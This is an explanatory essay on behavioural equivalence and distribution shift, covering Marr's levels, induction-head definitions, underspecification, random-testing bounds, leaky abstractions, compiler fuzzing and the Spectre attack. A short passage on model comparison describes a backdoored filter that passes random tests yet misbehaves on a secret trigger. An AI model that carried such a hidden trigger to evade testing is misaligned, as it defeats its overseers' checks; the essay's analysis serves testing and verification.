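# Why systems that behave alike in training can behave differently elsewhere

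## Role descriptions, structural descriptions and distributions

A pendulum clock and a marine chronometer both show the time. If both are set to Greenwich time and kept in a quiet room in Paris, their hands will agree closely. The clock runs on the swings of a weight on a rod, while the chronometer runs on a small wheel that turns back and forth against a spiral spring. For the small swings used in clocks, the pendulum takes 2π√(L/g) to swing there and back, where L is the length of the rod and g is the local strength of gravity. The wheel takes 2π√(I/κ) to turn there and back, where I is the wheel's inertia and κ is the stiffness of the spring, so gravity does not enter its formula.

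A pendulum clock and a chronometer can show the same time until someone moves them. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer's pendulum clock lost 2 minutes 28 seconds a day in Cayenne, by Newton's account. Cayenne is near the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker than in Paris. Weaker gravity would not have slowed a chronometer, though nobody had built one yet. A ship's rolling disturbs a pendulum even more. The most accurate clocks of the early eighteenth century had pendulums and were impractical at sea (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2014), so John Harrison built his first sea timekeeper around balances and springs. Heat could still cause errors by making the metal expand, so Harrison had to combine different metals to cancel them out.

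Someone who has watched both devices only at home, and knows only that they keep time, cannot tell which one to take on a voyage. When is knowing a system's job enough to predict what it will do next?

The question is old in philosophy and cognitive science, and it has become a practical one in artificial intelligence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, and that outsiders can often study the leading ones only through their behaviour. Most of what people know about such a system is therefore what job it does and how well it has done it so far.

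A *role description* describes what a system does for its surroundings, in terms of its inputs, outputs and apparent purpose, but not how the system does it. An example is the child's definition "A clock is to tell time", which Simon (1996) contrasts in *The Sciences of the Artificial* with an account of the gears. A *structural description* gives the parts, representations and steps by which a system produces its behaviour. An *implementation* is one way of filling a role, and two implementations may differ at any level, from the algorithm to the hardware.

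People often rely on role descriptions, and usually succeed. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) points out that almost anyone can glance at the outside of an alarm clock and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. They assume that the clock will behave as designed. This method works only for designed behaviour. To predict what the clock will do when "pumped full of liquid helium", Dennett says, one has to go back to physics. Some descriptions fall in between, such as one that covers the gears but not the metal they are made of. Because a gear also has a role, the line between role and structure depends on where one draws the boundary of the thing described. Functional explanation, which accounts for behaviour by role, is attractive because it carries over between systems built differently.

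### Marr's three levels

The usual way of sorting such descriptions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose example in *Vision* (1982) was a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational, describes what the register does and why that is the right thing for it to do. The register adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price.

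These four rules, which Marr said define addition, also hold for arithmetic that returns to zero at some large total, as the mileage counter in an old car does. A till that returned to zero at £10,000 would agree with an ordinary till on every basket below that sum, so a tester who tried only household shopping would never find the difference. Even a description at the top level therefore needs to include the range over which it applies.

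Marr's second level is representation and algorithm. The cash register can hold numbers as decimal or binary digits, and it can add them as a schoolchild does, from the right, carrying when a column passes nine. The representation affects which properties of a number are easy to see. Decimal notation makes it easy to recognise a power of ten but hard to recognise a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The third level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the cash register. Marr also mentions a machine for playing noughts and crosses that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It follows the standard algorithm, which cannot lose.

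A role description sits at the top level and leaves out the other two. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, makes the same match: *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) equates its own "behavioural level" with Marr's computational one. Many role descriptions leave out half of the top level as well, since they give the what without the why. (Marr kept the word "implementation" for the physical device. Here it covers the choice of algorithm too.)

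Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Many algorithms can perform the same computation, and many devices can run the same algorithm, so one role description can apply to different systems. But different algorithms, Marr wrote, tend to fail in radically different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He had used such differences to investigate which algorithm the brain uses to match the images from the two eyes. He and Tomaso Poggio had published two algorithms for this task, in 1976 and 1979, based on the same computational theory. They came to believe, mainly because of evidence from human perception, that the brain does not use the first algorithm and does use something roughly like the second.

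### Networks, training and distributions

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights and the layout of the network together determine the output for each input. *Training* automatically adjusts the weights, in many small steps, to make the outputs fit a set of examples.

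The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which those examples are drawn. It determines which inputs appear and how often. A *held-out test set* is a batch of examples, usually from the same distribution, that the developers keep out of training and use to test the network afterwards. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. An input that is rare or absent under the training distribution is *off-distribution*.

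*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a small experiment that illustrates most of these terms. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like the mileage counter but returns to zero at 113, so that 60 + 60 gives 7. They trained it on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and held out others. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100% while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low, as one would expect of a network that had memorised a table. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose quickly to nearly 100% as well. When the researchers examined the weights and altered the network's internals, they found a compact procedure that does the sum for any pair.

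The description "gives the right answer on the training pairs" was true of the network both before and after the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that memorising and learning the rule both fit the training examples perfectly, but only the rule extends to the rest of the table. A test on held-out pairs exposed the difference in this case because the memorised answers did not cover them.

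A held-out test cannot detect differences that lie outside the distribution it samples. If every training and test basket comes to less than £200, adding more held-out baskets will not reveal that the till wraps round at £10,000. The first wholesale order would be a distribution shift. This is normal for complex systems, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives two reasons. Observers see only a small sample of what a system does, and a "task" usually extends well beyond the instances anyone has listed.

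Inputs that cause trouble can look ordinary. Ku and colleagues describe tests by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. The model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The role description "counts letters" does not distinguish these cases. But a language model's main training objective is to predict the next piece of text, and the number 30 is more common in text than 29. McCoy and colleagues had predicted from that objective alone, without examining the network's internals, that models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string. A failed role description can therefore sometimes be replaced with a better one without looking at the system's parts.

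### Two definitions of an induction head

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, applies the distinction between role and structure to how terms are defined. A *behavioural definition* sorts objects by what an observer can see them do in particular situations, while a *mechanistic definition* sorts them by the internal mechanism that produces the behaviour. Chan worries that researchers use the same word in both senses and then overestimate what they know about mechanisms. His main example is the term "induction head".

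A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most such models are *transformers*, a kind of network whose layers contain *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head spreads its attention over the earlier positions and brings information forward from them. An *induction head* continues patterns that have already occurred. For example, given the sequence A B C A B, it raises the probability of C.

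Researchers at the AI company Anthropic defined the term twice. Their mechanistic definition came from very small two-layer, attention-only transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the circuit, which needs two heads working together. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, which leaves a trace of the preceding B at C's position. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that trace and copies C into the prediction.

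The later definition of an induction head is behavioural. Researchers feed the model a random string of tokens, repeat the string, and give each head two scores. The prefix-matching score is the head's attention to the token that followed the current token when it last appeared. The copying score reflects how much the head then raises the model's prediction of the token it attends to. A head that scores high on both is an induction head, whatever circuit produces the scores.

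In Chan's account, both kinds of definition are useful. Behavioural definitions are far easier to check, and they remain usable when people are confused about mechanism. People who believed that fire was the escape of a substance called phlogiston could still identify it as the hot orange stuff that cooks food. Sometimes the behaviour itself is what matters, as when an AI seizes power from humans, whatever its internals look like. A correct mechanistic definition allows more predictions. Someone who knows that a head belongs to the two-step circuit can say roughly what it will do on somewhat different text, and how the model's behaviour will change if an experimenter removes it. Such a definition also gives better evidence that the things it groups under one name belong together.

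The two-step circuit may not correctly describe a given induction head. It is the minimal way to build one, as Alexandre Variengien notes in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, but heads can also match longer stretches of text or draw on several other heads. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, so researchers who study them mostly use the scores instead.

The prefix-matching and copying scores identify induction heads only loosely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both to the 1,024 heads of one of Meta's Llama models, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, so about fifty heads passed each test. Seven passed both, compared with the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that induction heads should in principle be identified by their mechanism,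 but ranks heads by prefix matching alone and takes the top fifty. One argument for leaving out copying is that it distinguishes heads poorly, since *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that nearly all heads have some ability to copy. But a head can score high and still do a different job. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined heads that carry a summary of the task a prompt illustrates, and found that in most models they were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, although few were among the top induction heads.

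Variengien's explanation is that random tokens are distributed differently from ordinary text. They have none of its regularities except the repetition the experimenter added. A head that does something complex on ordinary text may therefore only continue the repetition on random tokens, and it will then score like a simple copier. For instance, some high-scoring heads follow a sentence through its translations into other languages and allow for the different word order, which no test on random tokens would reveal.

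Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, looked for such differences directly in a cluster of induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. They gave the model a phrase from *Richard III* seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, so that it no longer helped to predict what came next, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Heads can therefore share a name and a basic attention pattern and still respond differently once a phrase occurs more than twice, though we cannot tell from a handful of heads in one small model how common such differences are.

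## What it means for two systems to be behaviourally equivalent

Whether two systems behave alike depends on the inputs they are given, as it did with Saanum and Schulz's induction heads. To claim equivalence precisely, we have to specify those inputs.

Let f and g be two systems, and let f(x) and g(x) be their outputs on the input x. The systems are equivalent on a finite list of inputs if f(x) = g(x) for every x on the list. This is the easiest kind of equivalence to check, since anyone who can run both systems can compare their outputs.

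A claim about a distribution goes further, since it covers inputs that nobody has run. It needs two tolerances. Let ε be the largest difference between outputs that one is willing to ignore, and δ the largest share of inputs on which one will accept a bigger difference. Then f and g are equivalent on a distribution P, within ε and δ, if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| > ε ] ≤ δ

when x comes at random from P. Outputs that are not numbers need some other measure of difference, such as whether two answers name the same city. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them one compares the probabilities of answers rather than single answers.

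The strictest claim is that f(x) = g(x) for every input the systems can accept, including inputs that will never occur. Such systems are equivalent on every sample and every distribution. Equivalence on one distribution P does not establish this strictest claim, even when ε and δ are both zero, because the systems can still differ on inputs to which P gives zero probability.

Small tolerances can also add up. If each new version of a model disagrees with the previous one on at most 1% of inputs, every update passes a 1% test, but after twenty updates the newest version may disagree with the original on up to 20% of inputs.

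### Two inputs that always match

Suppose a system receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its job is to report x₁. In all the training data the two numbers are equal. They might be the readings of two good thermometers on the same wall. For any number c, the function

f_c(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

fits these data perfectly, because the bracket is always zero. With c = 0 the function reads the first thermometer. With c = −1 it reads the second, and with c = −½ it takes the average. With c = 1,000 it multiplies any gap between the thermometers by a thousand and adds the result to the first reading. A held-out test from the same distribution also has x₁ = x₂ throughout, so every one of these functions passes it without an error. They are equivalent on the distribution with both tolerances at zero.

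Then the second thermometer breaks and shows 0 while the first shows 1. The function now returns 1 + c. The right answer is 1, which the function returns only if c = 0. If c = −1 it returns 0, and if c = 1,000 it returns 1,001. Since c can be any number, so can the output. Machine-learning researchers, following D'Amour and colleagues, use the term "underspecification" for cases where many models fit the same data equally well.

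The training method and the starting weights determine c, which the data leave open. Write the function as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w₁ = 1 + c and w₂ = −c. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start at 0, they both end at ½, and the output at (1, 0) is ½. If they start at 3 and 0, they end at 2 and −1, and the output at (1, 0) is 2. More data of the same kind would not change either result.

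Small differences between the thermometers help a little, because they make functions with a large c produce visible errors. If the readings sometimes differ by as much as 0.001, a tester who tolerates errors of up to 0.01 will reject any c above 10 or below −10. The remaining functions can still give any answer from −9 to 11 at (1, 0).

### What a clean test run is worth

Random tests can limit how often two systems are likely to disagree on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose f and g disagree with probability δ on an input drawn from P. Then n independent tests drawn from P all miss the disagreement with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nδ), which falls to 5% when nδ is about 3. So if n tests find no disagreement, we can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate under P is at most about 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

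Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the two systems are nearly the same, which also depends on how likely that was before anyone tested them. Even with a bound of 0.03%, a service that answers a million queries a day could give 300 different answers a day after the switch. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take three million clean tests. The tests must also be independent draws from P, which ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty questions would not be.

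The guarantee weakens when the inputs in use come from a different distribution, D. Suppose that no input is more than W times as likely under D as under P. Then the disagreement rate between f and g under D is at most W times the rate under P. With 10,000 tests without a disagreement and W = 100, the bound is 3%. At W = 3,333, it reaches 100% and is no longer useful. Factors of that size are common with text. For example, a phrase that appears in one test prompt in a million may appear in every prompt that a particular customer's software sends.

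If an input never occurs under P, no value of W is large enough, so there is no bound. The broken thermometer at (1, 0) and the till's first £10,000 order are both such inputs.

One response is to measure agreement away from the data as well. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a "Rashomon set" of models that all predict well, defines two scores for a pair of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The distributional score is the share of inputs on which the two models agree when inputs come from the data distribution, and in practice one computes it on a held-out test set. The geometric score is the share on which they agree when inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. The gap between the scores is at most the total variation between the data distribution and the even one, which is the largest difference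 in the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs.

The thermometer functions show how far apart the two scores can be. f₀ and f₁ agree only where x₁ = x₂. If only exact matches count, their distributional score is 1, but their geometric score is 0 because a line has no area.

In a less extreme case, Santos and colleagues trained a support vector machine and a small neural network on an artificial dataset with two input variables. Both reached 94% accuracy, so each was wrong on 6% of the test points and they disagreed on at most 12%. But they agreed on only 45% of the whole input space.

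In the main experiment, the researchers trained two decision trees on each of 92 public datasets, one grown to full size and one pruned. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to it. The researchers measured distributional agreement on held-out data and geometric agreement on 1,000 random points inside the box that the training data span. Distributional agreement was mostly above 0.7, while geometric agreement had a median of about 0.52. The two scores were fairly well correlated (0.745), but on several datasets the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test data and less than 30% of the space.

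These figures probably overstate how often two models that someone would choose between in practice have such a gap. The pruning method removes branches until only the root is left, and the experiment used the most severe setting in that sequence, so many of the pruned trees may have given nearly the same answer for every input. On some datasets, pruning lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. Evenly spread inputs also include many that cannot occur, such as a newborn who has smoked for forty years, and disagreement about those inputs is harmless.

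A high geometric score does not guarantee agreement on the data either. Santos and colleagues found no dataset with high geometric and low distributional agreement. They explain that models which agree across the whole space must agree on any sample from it, but this is strictly true only when the models agree everywhere. In another of the paper's illustrations, two models agreed on 95% of the space but differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy, because many of the test points lay in the thin bands where they disagreed.

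### The same function, the same algorithm, the same in every program

Cognitive scientists distinguish weak from strong equivalence between systems. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also compute it by the same algorithm. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this distinction in *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) later discussed it.

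Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, illustrates the difference with a computer that the philosopher Owen Flanagan imagined. Given any whole number from 1 to 5, the computer returns the same number, but given 6 it returns 126. One procedure that does this outputs (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another computes the same product but adds 2n − n instead of n. The procedures agree for every n, so they are weakly equivalent. For strong equivalence, Buller also requires that each intermediate state of one procedure match exactly one state of the other, in the same order, and the extra subtraction rules that out. Flanagan thought either procedure should count as a good explanation of the computer. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens between input and output, and that at most one can be true.

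Someone who only wants to predict the computer's answers can side with Flanagan. But the observer decides what counts as output, and can include response time. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, describes an experiment in which Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. A person could stop searching at a match or always search the whole list, and both methods give the same answers. With a list of four, though, stopping at a match takes 2.5 comparisons on average when the item is there and 4 when it is not, so each extra item on the list should add about twice as much time to a "no" as to a "yes". Sternberg found that it added the same amount to both, which suggests that people search the whole list every time, though Pylyshyn notes that some disagreement about this persists. Two systems that give the same answers may thus be easy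 to tell apart by their timing, without examining their internals.

Writers also use "weak equivalence" for claims of very different strength. Pylyshyn applies it to a theory that accounts only for the behaviour observed in a laboratory, which is a finite sample. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, apply it to systems that compute the same input-output function, which would cover all inputs. (They reserve "strong" for a looser match on seven features of a process, such as trial and revision, and call the match of algorithm and architecture "hard" equivalence.)

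The difference between the two readings matters for a language model called Centaur. Binz and colleagues trained it on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted people's choices in new tasks better than models psychologists had built for those tasks. But its predictions no longer matched people's choices when researchers reworded a task so that it meant something different to people. When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur also often still predicted the choices people usually make. Richardson and colleagues conclude that it is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. Strictly, even that is too generous, because if people respond to the new wording and Centaur does not, the two have different input-output functions. The earlier tests showed agreement only on a distribution of tasks.

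Pylyshyn gives a simpler example of a pattern that depends on its surroundings. A sealed box emits electrical blips, and a single blip nearly always follows a double one. The order reverses only after a certain longer pattern. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code. A single blip is "e", a double one is "i", and the longer pattern is "c", so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". A simulation of this pattern would be easy to write, but it would be no guide to the box's later behaviour, because the pattern would disappear if the box started sending German, even with the same wiring.

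Computer scientists define equivalence between pieces of code in terms of the programs that could contain them. A *context* is a program with a hole where a piece of code can go. *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024) defines two pieces p and q as *contextually equivalent* if, in every context, the program with p in the hole terminates exactly when the program with q does. Termination can reveal differences in results, because a context can inspect a result and then run forever unless it is, say, 7. Each context is in effect a test, and the definition covers every test that someone could write in the language.

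A richer language can therefore break an equivalence. *Contrasting Exceptions and Continuations* takes an example from the computer scientist Peter Landin. Let M be an expression that produces a pair of values. In a language where nothing can change once a program has set it, M is equivalent to a longer expression that takes the first part of M and the second part of M and joins them into a pair. Adding assignment, the ability to change a stored value, leaves both expressions as they were but allows new programs around them. Suppose M calls a function supplied by the surrounding program, and this function counts its own calls and returns the count twice, as a pair. M then produces (1, 1). The longer expression calls the function twice, taking 1 from the first call and 2 from the second, so it produces (1, 2).

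In *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, Felleisen used behavioural equivalence to measure what a language can express. He proved that if adding a construct to a language breaks equivalences that used to hold, programmers could not have defined that construct in the old language as a mere abbreviation.

Translating a program into machine code can also enlarge the range of contexts. *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018) points out that the code around a compiled component, some of which may be an attacker's, may interact with it in ways the original language did not allow. Compilers that aim to preserve equivalence therefore often insert checks that halt the program when they detect such an interaction.

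Nobody can try every context, so researchers prove contextual equivalence from the text of the programs and the rules of the language. Felleisen's proof rules for one small language never yield a false equivalence, but they cannot prove some true ones. Such a proof covers untested inputs because it starts from a structural description.

### Quus, grue and Block's machine

Philosophers have long known that a finite record fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. All of this person's answers fit both addition and "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

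A tester could expose quus by asking for that sum, but another quus-like rule, with its threshold above the largest number tried, would still pass. For any finite set of tests, you can construct a different function that passes them all by adding to the expected function a term that is zero on every tested input. The product in Flanagan's computer is zero for the inputs 1 to 5, and c(x₁ − x₂) is zero on the whole line x₁ = x₂.

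Kripke was making a more radical point than one about untested sums. His sceptic claims that no fact about the person, inner or outer, settles whether they meant plus or quus. Kripke rejects the reply that a machine's workings would settle the matter, arguing that machines break down and only the designer's intentions determine which outputs count as breakdowns. This objection is about meaning, and an engineer can still find out from the circuit what number will appear on the display, whatever the operation is called.

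In Nelson Goodman's "grue" example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the dividing line is a date. An object is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald examined after that time. Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If one takes "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic, the definition of "green" has to include a date. He thought that people rightly prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions, a reason that does not come from the examined emeralds themselves.

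Grue is harder to test for than quus. Someone who suspects quus can type in larger numbers today, but tests run before a system's release can't include inputs from after it. The rule of three doesn't help, because it assumes that the tests are random draws from the inputs that matter, and nobody can yet sample next year's inputs.

Two systems can behave alike over an entire range of inputs, and this still leaves open how each one works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. Within that hour the machine responds as sensibly as a person, yet Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster. After the hour, the difference in mechanism shows in behaviour, because the table has no more entries while a person can go on talking.

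Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many sequences. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of only 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A system of realistic size that does well on long and varied conversations cannot have stored every possible sequence, so its performance and size together are some evidence about its mechanism. They are evidence against a lookup table, but they don't rule out quus, because a program for quus needs only one more line of code than a program for plus.

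### Whether agreement within a tolerance is enough

Engineers face a version of this problem whenever they replace one model with another. If a team retrains a model on newer data, or quantises it (stores its weights with fewer digits), they may need to know whether the result is still the same model. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that tests can prove two models different, since one disagreement is enough, but can't prove them the same. He cites the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. For any finite set of test results, there are therefore networks that match all of them and differ elsewhere. The thermometer functions are an example of this with two weights.

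Conventional software differs less from this than Glukhov suggests when he describes it as fully testable, at least in principle, against its specification. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. Programmers trust such a routine because they know what it should do and can reason from its code. A trained network has fixed weights, much as the routine has fixed code, but usually no one has written down what the network should do on every input.

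Glukhov argues that two models whose outputs agree on the tested inputs may still differ on others. Someone could alter a model so that it passes every test but misbehaves on one particular input, which is a serious worry where security is at stake. He therefore opposes treating two models as the same for all practical purposes if their outputs agree within acceptable tolerances. He grants that this view fits engineering practice, lets teams swap one component for another and requires no theory of what goes on inside the models.

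How much that matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If a company replacing its spam filter draws 10,000 messages at random from last week's mail and finds no disagreements between the old and new filters, it can conclude by the rule of three that they will differ on very few messages while the mail stays much the same. It doesn't need the filters to be identical in Glukhov's sense. But suppose someone has altered the new filter to let through any message containing a secret string of twelve random letters. There are about 10¹⁷ such strings, so random tests will almost certainly miss the right one, while the attacker can put it in every message. No realistic number of tests gives a useful bound on how often the filters will disagree about the attacker's messages.

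If we read the argument as requiring certainty, it counts against every conclusion drawn from a finite record, including those about bridges and medicines, so it may prove too much. Glukhov's own recommendation is modest. He asks people who call two models the same to say in what sense, since he thinks comparing their structure doesn't settle the question either, because networks can give the same output on every input and still differ inside. For a claim about behaviour, that means naming the region of inputs and the tolerance. Without them, he says, similar scores show only that both models are adequate to the task.

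His opponents could accept this, since "agrees within 1% on last month's customer emails" already names a region and a tolerance. A similar claim about the thermometer functions would be that they agree exactly wherever x₁ = x₂, which clearly does not cover a broken thermometer.

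## Leaky abstractions in software, hardware and served models

While a component works well, observers learn little about where its working range ends. Simon explains why in the first chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, which began as a lecture in 1968. He describes an electric motor that drives a planing machine and has to reverse each time the machine's bed reaches the end of its travel. As long as the motor keeps up, its movements follow the bed, and an observer learns only what the task required. If the task calls for quicker reversals than the motor can manage, it lags, and the lag reveals something about the parts that limit it. Simon says the properties of the inner system then "show through". Similarly, a bridge in normal use behaves as a level surface for traffic, and overloading it reveals properties of its structure.

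Good designers try to prevent this by insulating the inner system from its surroundings, as Harrison did when he combined metals to cancel the effects of heat. The insulation makes the role description more reliable, but it also hides small irregularities that might have warned a user of trouble.

Programmers call a simplified view of a complicated system an *abstraction*. In his 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction *leaks* when a detail it leaves out changes the behaviour that people used it to predict.

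### Reliable delivery and equivalent queries

Spolsky's main example is TCP, which computers use to send most web pages and emails. It runs on top of a simpler method, IP, which sends data in small packets that may be lost, damaged or delivered out of order. TCP checks what arrives, resends lost packets and puts everything back in order. A programmer can then treat the connection as a pipe in which whatever goes in at one end comes out at the other.

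If the network loses each packet with probability p, independently of the others, getting one packet through takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. That is about 1.01 if the network loses 1% of packets, 2 if it loses half, and 100 if it loses 99%. The data still arrive intact but more slowly as p rises, as in Spolsky's example of a computer on an overloaded hub. If the cable is cut, p is 1 and nothing arrives. The description "delivers the data" leaves out p, but nobody notices this while p is small.

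Spolsky's other main example is SQL, a language in which the user states which database records to find and the server works out how to find them. Adding the condition a = c to a query that already requires a = b and b = c cannot change the result, yet some servers answer much faster with it. A likely reason is that these servers don't infer a = c themselves, so without the extra condition they never consider search plans that use it. As in Sternberg's memory experiment, the timing provides evidence about the procedure even though the answers are the same.

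Jeff Atwood measured a milder case in his Coding Horror post *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*. Fetching the 48 most recent questions from Stack Overflow took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only their IDs took 260 milliseconds, and looking up the questions by ID took 3 milliseconds each, so this apparently clumsier method took 260 + 48 × 3 = 404 milliseconds. Both methods return the same questions, but the difference in speed matters to someone whose website runs the query on every page.

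### Compilers that agree until the program is unusual

A leak can also change a program's output. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and the C standard specifies what the translated program should do. Different compilers should therefore produce programs with the same output, and on ordinary code they nearly always do. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested whether this also holds for unusual code. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a number summarising the final values of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

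Comparing compilers' outputs works as a test only if each program has exactly one correct output, and C makes this hard. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", which leave a program without any meaning, and 52 kinds of "unspecified behaviour", where the compiler may choose between options. Adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, even though they also turned the largest integer plus 1 into the most negative integer. Csmith avoids all such cases, so a disagreement between compilers points to a bug rather than a gap in the standard.

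Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a five-line function that tested whether 1 was greater than 255, so the compiled function returned true. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

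These programs combined basic features such as arithmetic, loops and function calls in ways that people rarely write, but they did not strain the compilers as too much weight strains a bridge. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of the compiler's lines that ran during the tests only from 75.1% to 75.6%. This suggests that the usual tests had already run most of the faulty code without triggering the faults. The researchers also never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program, which is why majority voting worked. This fits Marr's remark that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

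One compiler, CompCert, did much better. Its developers had proved mathematically that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong translations. The wrong translations they had found in earlier versions all came from outside the proof. Six were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover, and two others arose because the formal description of the target processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

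Without a proof, a clean run of random tests is hard to interpret. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, used Csmith and a newer tool, YARPGen, to test a C compiler written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In early tests, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr had an OpenAI coding model fix 11 bugs, and about 200,000 tests with each tool then found no more. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.0015%, but only for the kinds of programs the tools generate. Regehr expects more bugs outside that range.

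Experience with older compilers supports him. After Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, not because no bugs remain. In 2026 a writer for the research firm SemiAnalysis spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that examined LLVM's code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, many of them wrong translations, even though researchers had been testing LLVM with random programs for well over a decade.

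### Processors that leak through timing

An instruction set lists the instructions that a family of processors accepts and the result each one should give. A program written for an instruction set can run on any processor that follows it. Traditionally the instruction set doesn't specify how long an instruction takes, so designers are free to make chips faster. One way is to have the chip predict which way a decision in the program will go and start on the next steps early. If the prediction is wrong, the chip discards the results.

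In January 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a chip's predictions about which instructions it will run next. Suppose a program checks that an index is within a list, reads the item at that index, and then uses the item's value to choose which of 256 memory locations to read next. An attacker first supplies many valid indices, so that the chip comes to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then supplies an index that points beyond the list, to a secret. Before the check finishes, the chip reads the secret and the location it selects. The check fails and the chip discards both values, as it should. But a copy of the selected location remains in the cache, a small, fast memory, so the next read from that location takes less time. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations and works out the secret from which one is fastest.

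Every instruction gave the correct result, so a tester who compared only results would have found no fault. The attacker learned the secret by also measuring time, which extended the range of observations much as assignment extended the range of contexts in Landin's example of contextual equivalence.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

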